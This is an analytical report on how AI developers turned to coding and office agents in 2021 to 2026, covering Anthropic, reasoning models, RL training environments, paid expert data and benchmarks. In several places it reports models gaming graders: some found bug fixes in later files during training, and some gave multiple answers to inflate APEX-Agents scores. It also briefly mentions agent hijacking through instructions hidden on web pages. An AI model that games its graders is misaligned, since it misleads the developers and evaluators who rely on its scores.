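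In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors, which described a much larger plan. According to Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which summarises TechCrunch's report, Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion in two years and enter more than a dozen industries. It expected its next model to be ten times as capable as the best then available and to require $1 billion of spending over 18 months. It estimated that training the model would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations, roughly 30 times what GPT-3 had needed.

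In the document, Anthropic told investors that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy" (AIwire, 2023) and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. This is almost exactly what this report calls a race. The document is good evidence that the founders thought investors would pay for general automation and a lasting lead, but weak evidence of what every founder privately expected, because companies exaggerate when they ask for money.

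The cloud companies funded the developers. Fortune (2023) reported that Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022 for a stake of about 10 percent, and that Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion. By then, Microsoft had reportedly committed another $10 billion to OpenAI. All three sold computing power, so a developer that trained ever larger models was a customer as well as an investment.

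Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's later technology once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, so both companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The Information reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This gave Microsoft some protection against OpenAI declaring success because of a test score. The clause determined who could use which technology, and OpenAI's researchers need not have accepted it as a definition of intelligence. It differed from the 2018 definition, which concerned the work a system could do, because a system that did most human work at a loss might not have qualified.

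### Anthropic's early work on code

*The Making of Claude Code*, Anthropic's history of its coding tools, begins in 2021, the year the company was founded. Chinese outlets reported the history as new in July 2026, although Anthropic's *Features* page dates it to February. Anthropic was already successful when it published this account of its own foresight.

字母榜's *亲历者讲述* (2026) reports that Dawn Drain, who joined Anthropic in 2021, spent most of her first three years trying to make a model that could program at least as well as she could. The team began by having models write one small function and then test it, and the functions often failed. In 2022 (2021 according to 赵), Anthropic built its first product, a programming assistant inside a code editor. It answered each question with several suggestions but could not look through a project's files or run anything.

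Drain and colleagues in reinforcement learning then gave the model a command line inside a sealed-off environment, so that it could run its code and see the output. By 2023 it could also search through files. Editing existing programs was harder, because the model had to specify exactly which lines to delete and which to add, and Drain joked that teaching it this took embarrassingly long. This work led to clide, an internal command-line tool that was slow and needed long, obscure commands. Drain once used it to send a question about a whole folder of files to a hundred copies of a small Claude model simultaneously.

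Boris Cherny joined Anthropic's experimental products group in September 2024. A colleague told him to use a tool called clide for a change he had written by hand, and it produced the five or ten lines by itself. Cherny then built his own prototype in about two days. The prototype got two or three likes on the company's internal chat, but the next day he found a colleague writing code with it. In December Anthropic approved a two-week sprint by six or seven people to turn the prototype into Claude Code, which it released in 2025.

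An internal plan from 2021 is better evidence of what Anthropic believed at the time. Kaplan wrote the plan, titled *Concise Research Roadmap*, about half a year after the company's founding and more than a year before ChatGPT's release. A copyright lawsuit revealed it, according to 雷峰网's *5 年前的机密文档被泄露*. The company would first test its approach by building an assistant that wrote, corrected and explained software through conversation and eventually worked like a fellow engineer. The plan called for data on code changes and debugging, and for reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools. In the comments, Amodei proposed demonstrating tool use first and building the best programming assistant in the long run. Amanda Askell, who worked on alignment, worried that the company might study safety in ordinary language while it built capabilities in code.

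This supports the claim that Anthropic chose code before code earned it any money. But 雷峰网 overstates the plan's importance by presenting it as a script for the company's later success. The plan also covered very large models, long documents, interpretability and other subjects, and readers in 2026 naturally notice the items that succeeded. The company's leaders also did not foresee the product. In Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026), Cherny says the internal tool spread so quickly that Amodei asked Cherny whether he was forcing engineers to use it.

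Other companies also saw early that language models could program. In the summer of 2021, OpenAI described Codex, a model trained on public code, and Microsoft's GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant built on it. DeepMind's AlphaCode entered simulated programming contests in 2022. OpenAI withdrew its separate Codex models in March 2023 because its general models could do the same work. Anthropic differed mainly in how long it gave code special attention while code was still a minor business.

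That attention paid off commercially in 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and Lee (2025) describes the "explosive growth" over the following year of several coding tools that used Claude, including Cursor, Windsurf, Bolt.new and Lovable. Before that release, Cursor had used other companies' models by default, according to its co-founder Michael Truell in Anthropic's *Q&A*. Bolt.new launched in October and reached run-rate revenue of $4 million in four weeks. According to 赵, Amodei phoned its chief executive to say that no Anthropic customer had ever grown so fast, and demand from Bolt.new used up the capacity of Anthropic's chips.

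Anthropic sped up its work on Claude Code only after this. Demand from start-ups explains much better than belief why the company rushed to build its own product in December 2024, though belief does explain why it had a good coding model that year.

### How quickly reasoning models spread

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with the computing used for reinforcement learning, and also rose with the time the model spent reasoning about each question. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in a single attempt, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

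Scaling now applied to more than the first stage of training, and developers could also improve answers after training by spending more. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of output from the o1 preview, including reasoning hidden from the customer. Reasoning that ran to 10,000 tokens therefore added 60 cents to the price of an answer.

OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1. DeepSeek nevertheless previewed its own reasoning model in November, about ten weeks after o1's release. Alibaba followed within days and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, four months after o1, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a paper explaining the training. R1 matched o1 on the olympiad exam.

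The paper's central experiment was simple enough for others to repeat. DeepSeek gave a model that had finished only its first stage of training verifiable tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that had to pass tests. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program scored them. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the program gives the 4 correct ones a score of 1 and the rest 0. The average score is 0.25, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, is 0.43. The program subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, giving +1.73 for a correct answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. It then adjusts the model's weights to make correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

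Nobody had to rate the answers or write out the reasoning, yet the model's score on the olympiad exam rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. Its reasoning also grew longer, though DeepSeek had not asked for that. To make R1 itself, DeepSeek added some worked examples and further training, mainly to make the reasoning readable.

Earlier publications had helped make R1 possible. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that large models solve more problems when their prompts include examples of step-by-step reasoning, and in 2023 OpenAI published research on grading each step of a solution. DeepSeek had described its own scoring method in February 2024, seven months before o1. After R1's release, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's head of research, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, so his statement is fairly strong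 evidence that R1 was not simply a copy.

The release of o1 probably helped anyway, because it showed every laboratory that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and the charts showed that it kept working as they spent more. Engineers no longer had to wonder whether to try it. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. That may have improved DeepSeek's models, but o1's full reasoning was hidden, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly. In late January 2025, a small group at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30, using a small open model from Alibaba.

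The effect of staff moves is harder to assess. John Schulman, who had led much of OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning, joined Anthropic in August 2024, and Google brought back Shazeer the same month. Both companies released reasoning models within seven months, but neither has disclosed what the two men contributed, and both already employed many experts in the field. DeepSeek is the clearest case against staff moves as an explanation. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the team behind one of its main models included nobody who had returned from abroad.

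R1 also changed plans at other companies. 赵 reports that Moonshot AI, which had lost an expensive advertising contest with ByteDance's chatbot, cut its marketing and put the money into a model with a trillion weights. At Zhipu, the co-founder Tang Jie wrote to staff that he regretted that they had not made R1 themselves, but that it gave him new hope. He concluded that the basic method was now largely settled and most of the remaining work was engineering. After many evenings of argument, his team decided to concentrate on coding and agents.

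## 2025: paid work becomes the training target

DeepSeek's R1 learned from problems it could solve in a single written answer. An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded, so developers had to give agents somewhere to practise. These training environments are simulated workplaces or programs with tasks and a scoring rule.

Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI, describe a typical programming task. The environment is a copy of a software project from before a known bug was fixed, with tools for editing and running code. The model is prompted to fix the bug. When it decides it has finished, a grader, in this case an ordinary program, runs two sets of tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, to check that the fix didn't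 break anything else.

The developer runs the same task many times from the same starting point and scores the attempts against one another, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1. If 2 of 64 attempts succeed, each success gets a score of +5.57 and each failure −0.18. The weight update then gives every action in a successful attempt the same credit, including the pointless ones. Useful habits, such as running the tests before stopping, prevail only after training on many tasks.

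If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. At 2 percent, there is about a 73 percent chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. Once the model solves a task about 70 percent of the time, the developer may drop it, so developers need harder tasks as models improve.

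The model learns whatever the grader rewards, even if the developer wanted something else. Some models have found the fix for a bug in later versions of the project that were still in the files. The interviewees consistently named this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as a chief concern, and one founder said a grader needs many rounds of checking to prevent it.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task cost $480, assuming 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens. A developer that uses the task in five training runs would spend $2,400 on computing. The task itself usually costs between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain. Mechanize sells tasks, so it has a reason to make good ones look cheap compared with the computing.

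Human grading would cost far more. Mercor, which hires professionals to train AI models, puts their average rate at $90 an hour. If one of them spent an hour grading each of the 64 attempts, a single task in a single run would cost $5,760 to grade, twelve times the cost of the computing.

### Why software came first

Mathematics problems are also easy to check, and laboratories trained models on them at the same time as on code. But code had other advantages. Public archives hold years of past bugs, each with its fix and often with tests, so developers could turn them into training tasks. Developers can also set up a copy of a software project quickly, whereas building a convincing replica of an office program can take months.

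The people building coding agents also use them all day. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic explains that new features go to the company's own staff first, and that the team releases only those that enough of them keep using. When users complain, for example that the agent finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to go on, the team writes a test for that behaviour. To get similar feedback on an agent for insurance clerks, a laboratory would first have to find clerks to use it.

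Programmers are also expensive. Suppose a programmer who costs $75 an hour would need four hours for a task, or $300. An agent attempts it using $10 of compute, and the programmer spends half an hour, or $37.50, checking the result. If the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the programmer does the whole task after a failure, the average saving is

0.6 × $300 − $10 − $37.50 = $132.50.

For a worker who costs $20 an hour, the same calculation gives 0.6 × $80 − $10 − $10 = $28. To break even, the agent must succeed on about 16 percent of the programmer's tasks but 25 percent of the cheaper worker's. High wages therefore let a developer start selling an agent while it still fails most of the time.

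The example leaves out the number of workers. If employers had about five times as many tasks at $20 an hour as at $75, the cheaper work would offer the larger total saving. The example also assumes that the check catches every error. Suppose it misses one failure in ten, or 4 percent of all tasks, and each missed failure costs the employer $1,000. The average saving then falls by $40, which leaves a saving of $92.50 on the programmer's task and a loss of $12 on the $20-an-hour task. The employer's saving is also only an upper limit on what the developer can charge, and competition between developers will push the price well below it.

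### Coding agents go on sale

Anthropic released a trial version of Claude Code in February 2025. Willison recalls that it was just a bullet point in the announcement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wu told him that she used to read every permission request carefully and often refused.

Anthropic opened Claude Code to all its customers in May, alongside its Claude 4 models. In September it reported that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $500 million, and it later said this had reached $1 billion in November. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, also reported $1 billion that month, although it had to pay Anthropic and other developers for many of the models its customers used. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders*, reported that by January 2026 Claude Code's customers included Uber, Netflix and Salesforce, and that Microsoft's engineers were using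 it widely even though Microsoft sells a competing product.

OpenAI released a command-line agent, Codex CLI, in April 2025 and a version that ran on OpenAI's servers in May. Google opened its coding agent, Jules, to the public in May and added a command-line agent in June. Both companies had probably begun this work before Anthropic released Claude Code, even though their launches came after it. Google had announced Jules in December 2024, two months before Claude Code came out. OpenAI's May product used a version of its o3 model trained by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks, and such training is hard to plan and finish in three months. A command-line program is much easier to copy, since Cherny's first prototype at Anthropic took him about two days. Most likely, several laboratories were already training coding agents, and Claude Code influenced how they packaged them.

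### Buying other people's expertise

No public archive contains bankers' and lawyers' finished work along with tests to check it, so developers pay people to create one. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

Much of this work goes through intermediaries. Surge AI, one of the largest, had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024, according to Reuters. Mercor began in 2023 with hiring software, then switched to supplying experts to AI companies. Its run-rate revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million that September. SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that part of this growth came from customers who left a rival, Scale AI, after Meta bought 49 percent of that company. Mercor's run-rate revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026, according to *Mercor raises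 $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation* (Riley, 2026).

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor billed $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 percent came from makers of general models, so those companies spent roughly $560 million with this one supplier in six months. Mercor passes about two thirds of this money to its contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

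Other suppliers build training environments, such as copies of websites and programs, in which agents practise. A replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop its ChatGPT Agent, according to SemiAnalysis. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of the messaging program Slack. Fleet, a start-up that copies programs such as Excel and Salesforce, went from $1 million of run-rate revenue late in 2025 to more than $60 million by mid-2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip*. In September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That is still much less than developers spend on compute. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development in 2026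 was around $19 billion.

This market can make developers' models more alike even if no developer imitates another. Mercor's main customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it plans to open an office in Asia and seek work from Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. An exclusive set of tasks costs four or five times as much as one the supplier can resell, so a developer that wants to save money will train on some of the same tasks as its rivals. Developers can avoid this overlap by writing tasks themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were writing substantially more of their own tasks, and secrecy is one of their reasons.

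### Tests built on paid work

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published a test made up of work that professionals do for money. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it considers occupations in which at least 60 percent of the tasks are digital, giving more weight to important and frequent tasks, and selects those with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a combined $3 trillion a year.

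Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation ranked the human's product against a model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess, because Claude often wrote in the first person and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

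Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders judged its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI published the test even though a rival's model came first, which suggests that it wanted to measure progress as well as advertise. The tasks are easier than real work in one respect, because the prompt contains everything the model needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of this information, the models did worse.

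By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 88.3 percent on GDPval's public tasks, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor ran the test itself, so its figure may not be comparable with OpenAI's. It also wrote 132 new tasks of the same kind, and the model scored 75.8 percent on them. Mercor had earlier reported a wider gap for Claude Opus 5, which scored 85.6 percent on the public tasks and 62.9 percent on the extended version. The new tasks may be harder, or developers may have trained their models too closely on the public ones. Mercor sells new tasks, so it has a commercial interest in the second explanation.

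The models of 2025 did much worse on the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses finished projects bought from freelancers, including video games, product designs and architectural drawings. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Evaluators compared each agent's version with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of the 230 scored projects.

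That score dates from October 2025, and much better models have come out since. But it shows how much a result depends on the choice of work, because the models that failed here were close to matching professionals on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues chose self-contained office tasks, while Mazeika and colleagues chose whole projects, many of them visual. Mazeika's team also left out some programming, such as back-end development, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a web page.

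Mercor's own tests focus on a few well-paid professions. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) used written tasks for investment bankers, management consultants, corporate lawyers and doctors. A model grades the answers against experts' checklists, according to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*. OpenAI's GPT-5 led in the 2025 paper with 67.0 percent, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon now leads with 81.1 percent.

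*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on more realistic work. Each of its 480 tasks in banking, consulting or law requires an agent to search through files and use several programs. The best score rose from 24.0 percent in January 2026 to 49.6 percent in June.

In early July, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer. Graders checked only whether the right answer was present and ignored any wrong ones. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes the September revision, which gave no credit for such responses and made the tasks less ambiguous. The best score was then 68.6 percent, and it reached 84.2 percent by November. Scores from before and after the revision are not strictly comparable, but an increase of about 16 points in the last two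 months alone is very fast.

These tests have spread beyond the companies that made them. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on another developer's agent system, uses GDPval and APEX-Agents to measure professional work. A developer that reports scores on the same tests as its rivals has a reason to train for the same jobs.

*JobBench* (2026) objects that tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index select work mainly by its economic value, and so focus on replacing workers. It looks instead at which tasks workers say they want to hand over. A developer that trained its models for those tasks might build a product closer to the kind that Acemoglu, Restrepo and Brynjolfsson wanted.

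### Which jobs the tests leave out

If wages alone decided what developers worked on, tests of AI agents should be spread across fields in proportion to total pay. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, checked this for 43 tests containing 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to occupations in a US government database, and two people who checked some of the matches agreed with it about 90 percent of the time. They then compared how the tasks were distributed across fields with the number of workers and total pay in each field.

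Most of the tasks fell under computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6 percent of American workers. Other fields that people mostly do on computers hardly appeared:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The tests also included little work that involves dealing with other people, though nearly every job includes some. Personal care, which is badly paid and mostly physical, was largely absent.

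Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience has shaped the tests more than economic value has. Researchers favour work they can describe in a paragraph and check automatically. Management, for example, has an enormous wage bill, but a program can't check whether a reorganisation was a good idea.

The study covers public tests, many of them from universities, so it is better evidence about common practice in the field than about how any company spends its money. GDPval, a company-built test, covered more kinds of work than almost any other test in the sample.

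### How far revenue sets the research agenda

Developers' purchases are the strongest evidence that revenue directs their research. A company interested only in general intelligence would have little reason to pay bankers $150 an hour to build financial models. Demand has also moved from mathematics towards office work. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories focus on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and that filing reports or updating customer records is both. Another interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, likewise wrote that laboratories want models that do "economically valuable work", although he runs Mercor and was announcing its $750 million fundraising.

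Mathematical answers are at least as easy to check as code, so ease of checking alone doesn't explain why demand for mathematics held up less well. A founder who sells environments gave Barber and Denain another reason: skill at mathematics carries over less well to other tasks. A laboratory that cared only about general ability might therefore have cut back on mathematics too.

There is also good evidence of other motives. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with general language models, although no customer was paying for olympiad proofs. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced that May, found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices. It also recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing power by improving scheduling in the company's data centres, so such a project can serve science and also save money.

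In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models for dangerous behaviour, which brought neither company any obvious revenue. Safety research can help sales, though. Cherny told Nolan that Anthropic's safety mission appeals to companies worried about security and legal compliance. That gives Anthropic a much stronger commercial reason to study how attackers might take over an agent through instructions hidden on a web page than to study whether a model might secretly resist its developer.

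Spending on outside suppliers probably overstates how much revenue influences what developers train on, because they can write mathematics problems cheaply in-house but pay suppliers large sums for a replica of an accounting system. A breakdown of research computing by subject would be much better evidence, but developers do not publish one. Training on some kinds of paid work also serves a research goal. Agents that can manage long programming jobs are a step towards automating AI research, so a developer with that aim would train on code even if programmers were badly paid.

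On this evidence, agents started with code because it is easy to check, and revenue explains most of their spread into banking, law and office work. The Information reported that Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's applications, told staff in 2026 to concentrate on business customers and cut "side quests". The market for this kind of training was already large by that time.

### Whether skill at code carries over

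If learning to program enabled an agent to do any office job, developers would have little need to train it for each profession. Anthropic's experience supports part of this idea. People with no programming background used Claude Code to file taxes and book theatre tickets, and in January 2026 the company released Cowork, a version for such users. Cherny's team built it in about a week and a half, mostly with Claude Code. He told Nolan that Anthropic had planned to develop coding first because it would make the models better at using tools in general. Much office work consists of finding files, moving data and producing documents, which an agent can do by writing small programs.

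But developers still buy expert tasks, which is good evidence that the transfer is incomplete. Scores also vary widely. According to Mercor, Claude Opus 5.5 solves 98.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test of fixing bugs, but the best model scores only 27.4 percent on a test of 1,749 legal tasks written by lawyers. Some of that gap is probably due to different grading, and SWE-bench Verified is also old and its problems are public.

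The revised APEX-Agents test shows more specifically what is missing. Some of its tasks depend on preferences that appear only in a colleague's message or an old spreadsheet, and the instructions tell the agent to look there. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched the messages in only about 15 percent of their runs, though both did considerably better when they searched. In a typical bug-fixing task, the code and its tests contain nearly everything the agent needs, whereas a junior banker also has to find out how the boss wants the numbers done.

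## December 2025 to December 2026: rivals turn to coding and office agents

Twice within four months, OpenAI told its staff to put other work aside because of a rival. In early December 2025 the rival was Google, whose Gemini 3 model had won over many influential users and whose Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that Altman declared an eight-week "code red" and asked employees to concentrate on ChatGPT and the models behind it. He postponed advertising, a larger shopping service and, to a lesser extent, agents.

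OpenAI released its GPT-5.2 model later that month. Simo told reporters that it had been in development for months, so the code red added people near the end but did not start the project. The image generator OpenAI released on 16 December is better evidence of imitation, because the company wanted to match the excitement over Google's image model, Nano Banana.

By March 2026 OpenAI was more worried about Anthropic. At a company-wide meeting, the Wall Street Journal reported, Simo called Anthropic's success with businesses a "wake-up call" and put coding and business customers first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools*, which draws on the Journal, current and former employees complained that the company had too many projects and moved computing power between teams at short notice. Altman and Chen were still deciding what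 else to cut. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* lists many of the projects, some of which survived.

| Project | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Advertising | Postponed it in December, then introduced it in the free version of ChatGPT |
| Shopping in ChatGPT | Postponed its expansion in December and had cut it back by March |
| Agents | Delayed some work in December, then made coding and office work the priority in March |
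| Sora, a video app | Planned in March to move video generation into ChatGPT |
| Consumer devices and an "adult mode" | Kept both in March |

Sora briefly topped Apple's download chart in autumn 2025, but then its usage stalled. If compute costs were driving strategy, a company short of computing power would probably cut a project like this early.

Simo's words suggest that OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, which had made few products and stayed out of audio, images and video. OpenAI now wanted fewer products too, but it had already been moving toward coding and business customers. Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers* reports that Codex had passed two million weekly users by the time of the meeting, about four times as many as in January. During the December code red, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had said that he thought about business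 customers every day. The March decision therefore put more resources behind a product that was already growing. Customer demand gave OpenAI a reason to do this even without a rival, and Anthropic's sales showed how strong that demand was.

### Office agents, January to October 2026

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a trial version for Claude Max subscribers with Apple computers. Many workers were complaining that AI tools produced sloppy work that took more time to correct than it saved. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), Anthropic responded that Cowork had the same architecture as Claude Code, which software engineers would not rely on if they constantly had to correct its work.

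An article on the technology site The New Stack counted six companies that launched agents for office workers within four months: Anthropic, the search company Perplexity, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. According to *Why six AI labs built the same product for knowledge workers*, daily.dev's summary, the article attributed the launches to Claude Code's success. Some of the dates below come from an unsigned retelling, *Six AI Companies Release Near-Identical Agents for Knowledge Workers*. The table also includes later launches and one from China.

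| Date in 2026 | Company | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Anthropic | Claude Cowork |
| 25 February | Perplexity | Computer |
| 9 March | Microsoft | Copilot Cowork, on general sale from 16 June |
| March | Tencent | WorkBuddy |
| 16 April | OpenAI | Codex, rebuilt for more than programming |
| May | Google | Gemini Spark |
| July | OpenAI | ChatGPT Work |
| 8 October | Google | Gemini Agent, for selected customers |

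Microsoft built Copilot Cowork on Anthropic's Claude, so it did not need to copy Anthropic's technology. In TBPN Digest's *Microsoft launches Copilot Cowork* (2026), the Microsoft executive Lamanna recalls that programmers who got agents through Microsoft's GitHub Copilot found them impossible to give up, and predicts that office workers will feel the same within nine months. His prediction was optimistic, since Microsoft's Copilot had 20 million paying subscribers at the time of The New Stack's article, up by a third from the previous quarter but still under 5 percent of Microsoft's business customers. Copilot Cowork's pricing also came to resemble Anthropic's. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) explains that the price of each task depends on how much the agent uses the model, looks up information and calls other tools, and on how long it runs.

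OpenAI had already offered an agent that used a web browser in 2025, so it did not get the idea of an office agent from Anthropic either. Most users reportedly gave up on that agent because they could not tell what it was for. The rebuilt Codex, which could operate other programs, remember earlier work and run jobs on a schedule, appeared three months after Cowork. Anthropic had built Cowork in about a week and a half, so OpenAI had plenty of time to borrow features. ChatGPT Work then combined ChatGPT with Codex (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI pushes deeper into AI agents as Cursor joins intensifying enterprise race*).

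Better models probably explain why so many launches came at once. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, traffic from agents tripled in the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Agent traffic overtook traffic from people in early February, after Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger coding models. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) treats Opus 4.5 as the turning point. The firm has a reason to favor that account because it invests in Anthropic, but the traffic figures come from OpenRouter. Perplexity and Microsoft could respond to the same improvement by renting a frontier model instead of training one.

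Google began selling office agents before Anthropic did. Its Agentspace, launched in December 2024, let employees search across their company's systems and create agents, and in April 2025 Google added a tool that automated routine work from a plain description. According to 凤凰网's *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (2026), neither caught the public's attention, and Gemini Spark only barely caught it. So Google can't have taken the basic idea from Cowork, though it may well have learned how to present it from there.

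Google was also behind in coding. By its own figures, its new Gemini 4 Argon scored 57.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent. One Google employee told Business Insider that an early version of Argon did worse on some coding tasks than the older Claude Opus 5. An AI specialist who spoke to 赵 doubted that Google lacked models, chips, people or code. In his view, a large company's main model also has to serve search, chat and video, and its teams compete for resources. Advertising income may have allowed Google to be less focused, but it did not lead the company to choose a different product.

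### Why Chinese companies turned to coding later

By 2024, Chinese companies had seen that customers would pay for coding tools, but custom contracts and the habit of following OpenAI kept most of them from building a product around coding. In autumn 2025, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent became absorbed in competing over general chatbots. For the Lunar New Year, Tencent set aside 1 billion yuan in cash gifts for its chatbot's users, and Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan on free milk tea. An Alibaba manager had been arguing for autonomous coding agents since January 2025, but his argument got little attention because of the chatbot contest.

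A shortage of chips made this worse. A senior employee at one large company told 赵 that Anthropic had more of them than all Chinese developers combined. He was defending his industry's record and may have exaggerated, but the shortage was real. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had outrun its computing capacity. Someone who works on Huawei's coding tool told 赵 that Anthropic's early start also gave it better training data, because Claude Code users supply instructions, tests and comments on finished code that no public archive contains.

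Managers at the large companies began to pay attention in mid-2025, when they saw how much Cursor and Claude Code were earning. Alibaba pulled people from several teams to work behind closed doors for months on Qoder, a rival to Cursor that it released in August. When Anthropic cut off Chinese users in September, Zhipu offered to move them to its own coding plan for 20 yuan a month, about a seventh of Claude Pro's price. By December, Zhipu's run-rate revenue from selling access to its models had reportedly passed 100 million yuan.

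Imitation explains Zhipu's later business plan better than its original decision to concentrate on coding and agents. That decision came after DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, before Claude Code had earned much. In March 2026 Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said for the first time that the company was measuring itself against Anthropic. Zhipu had previously followed OpenAI, and a company that imitates whoever looks most successful would make this change.

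Wang Shengjie, who wrote the first lines of code for Tencent's WorkBuddy, told Zhao that he had wanted to make a counterpart to Claude Cowork. He dated the idea to early January, but Cowork came out on January 12, so he may have misremembered by a week or two. Tencent built WorkBuddy around the coding agent it had been developing for more than two years, much as Anthropic had built Cowork around Claude Code, and made it compatible with Anthropic's add-on format. By August, Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot also had office agents. A Tencent employee said that companies were still only trying these products out and that coding tools earned more.

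### How far behind open-weight models are

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index that combines many tests. He looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

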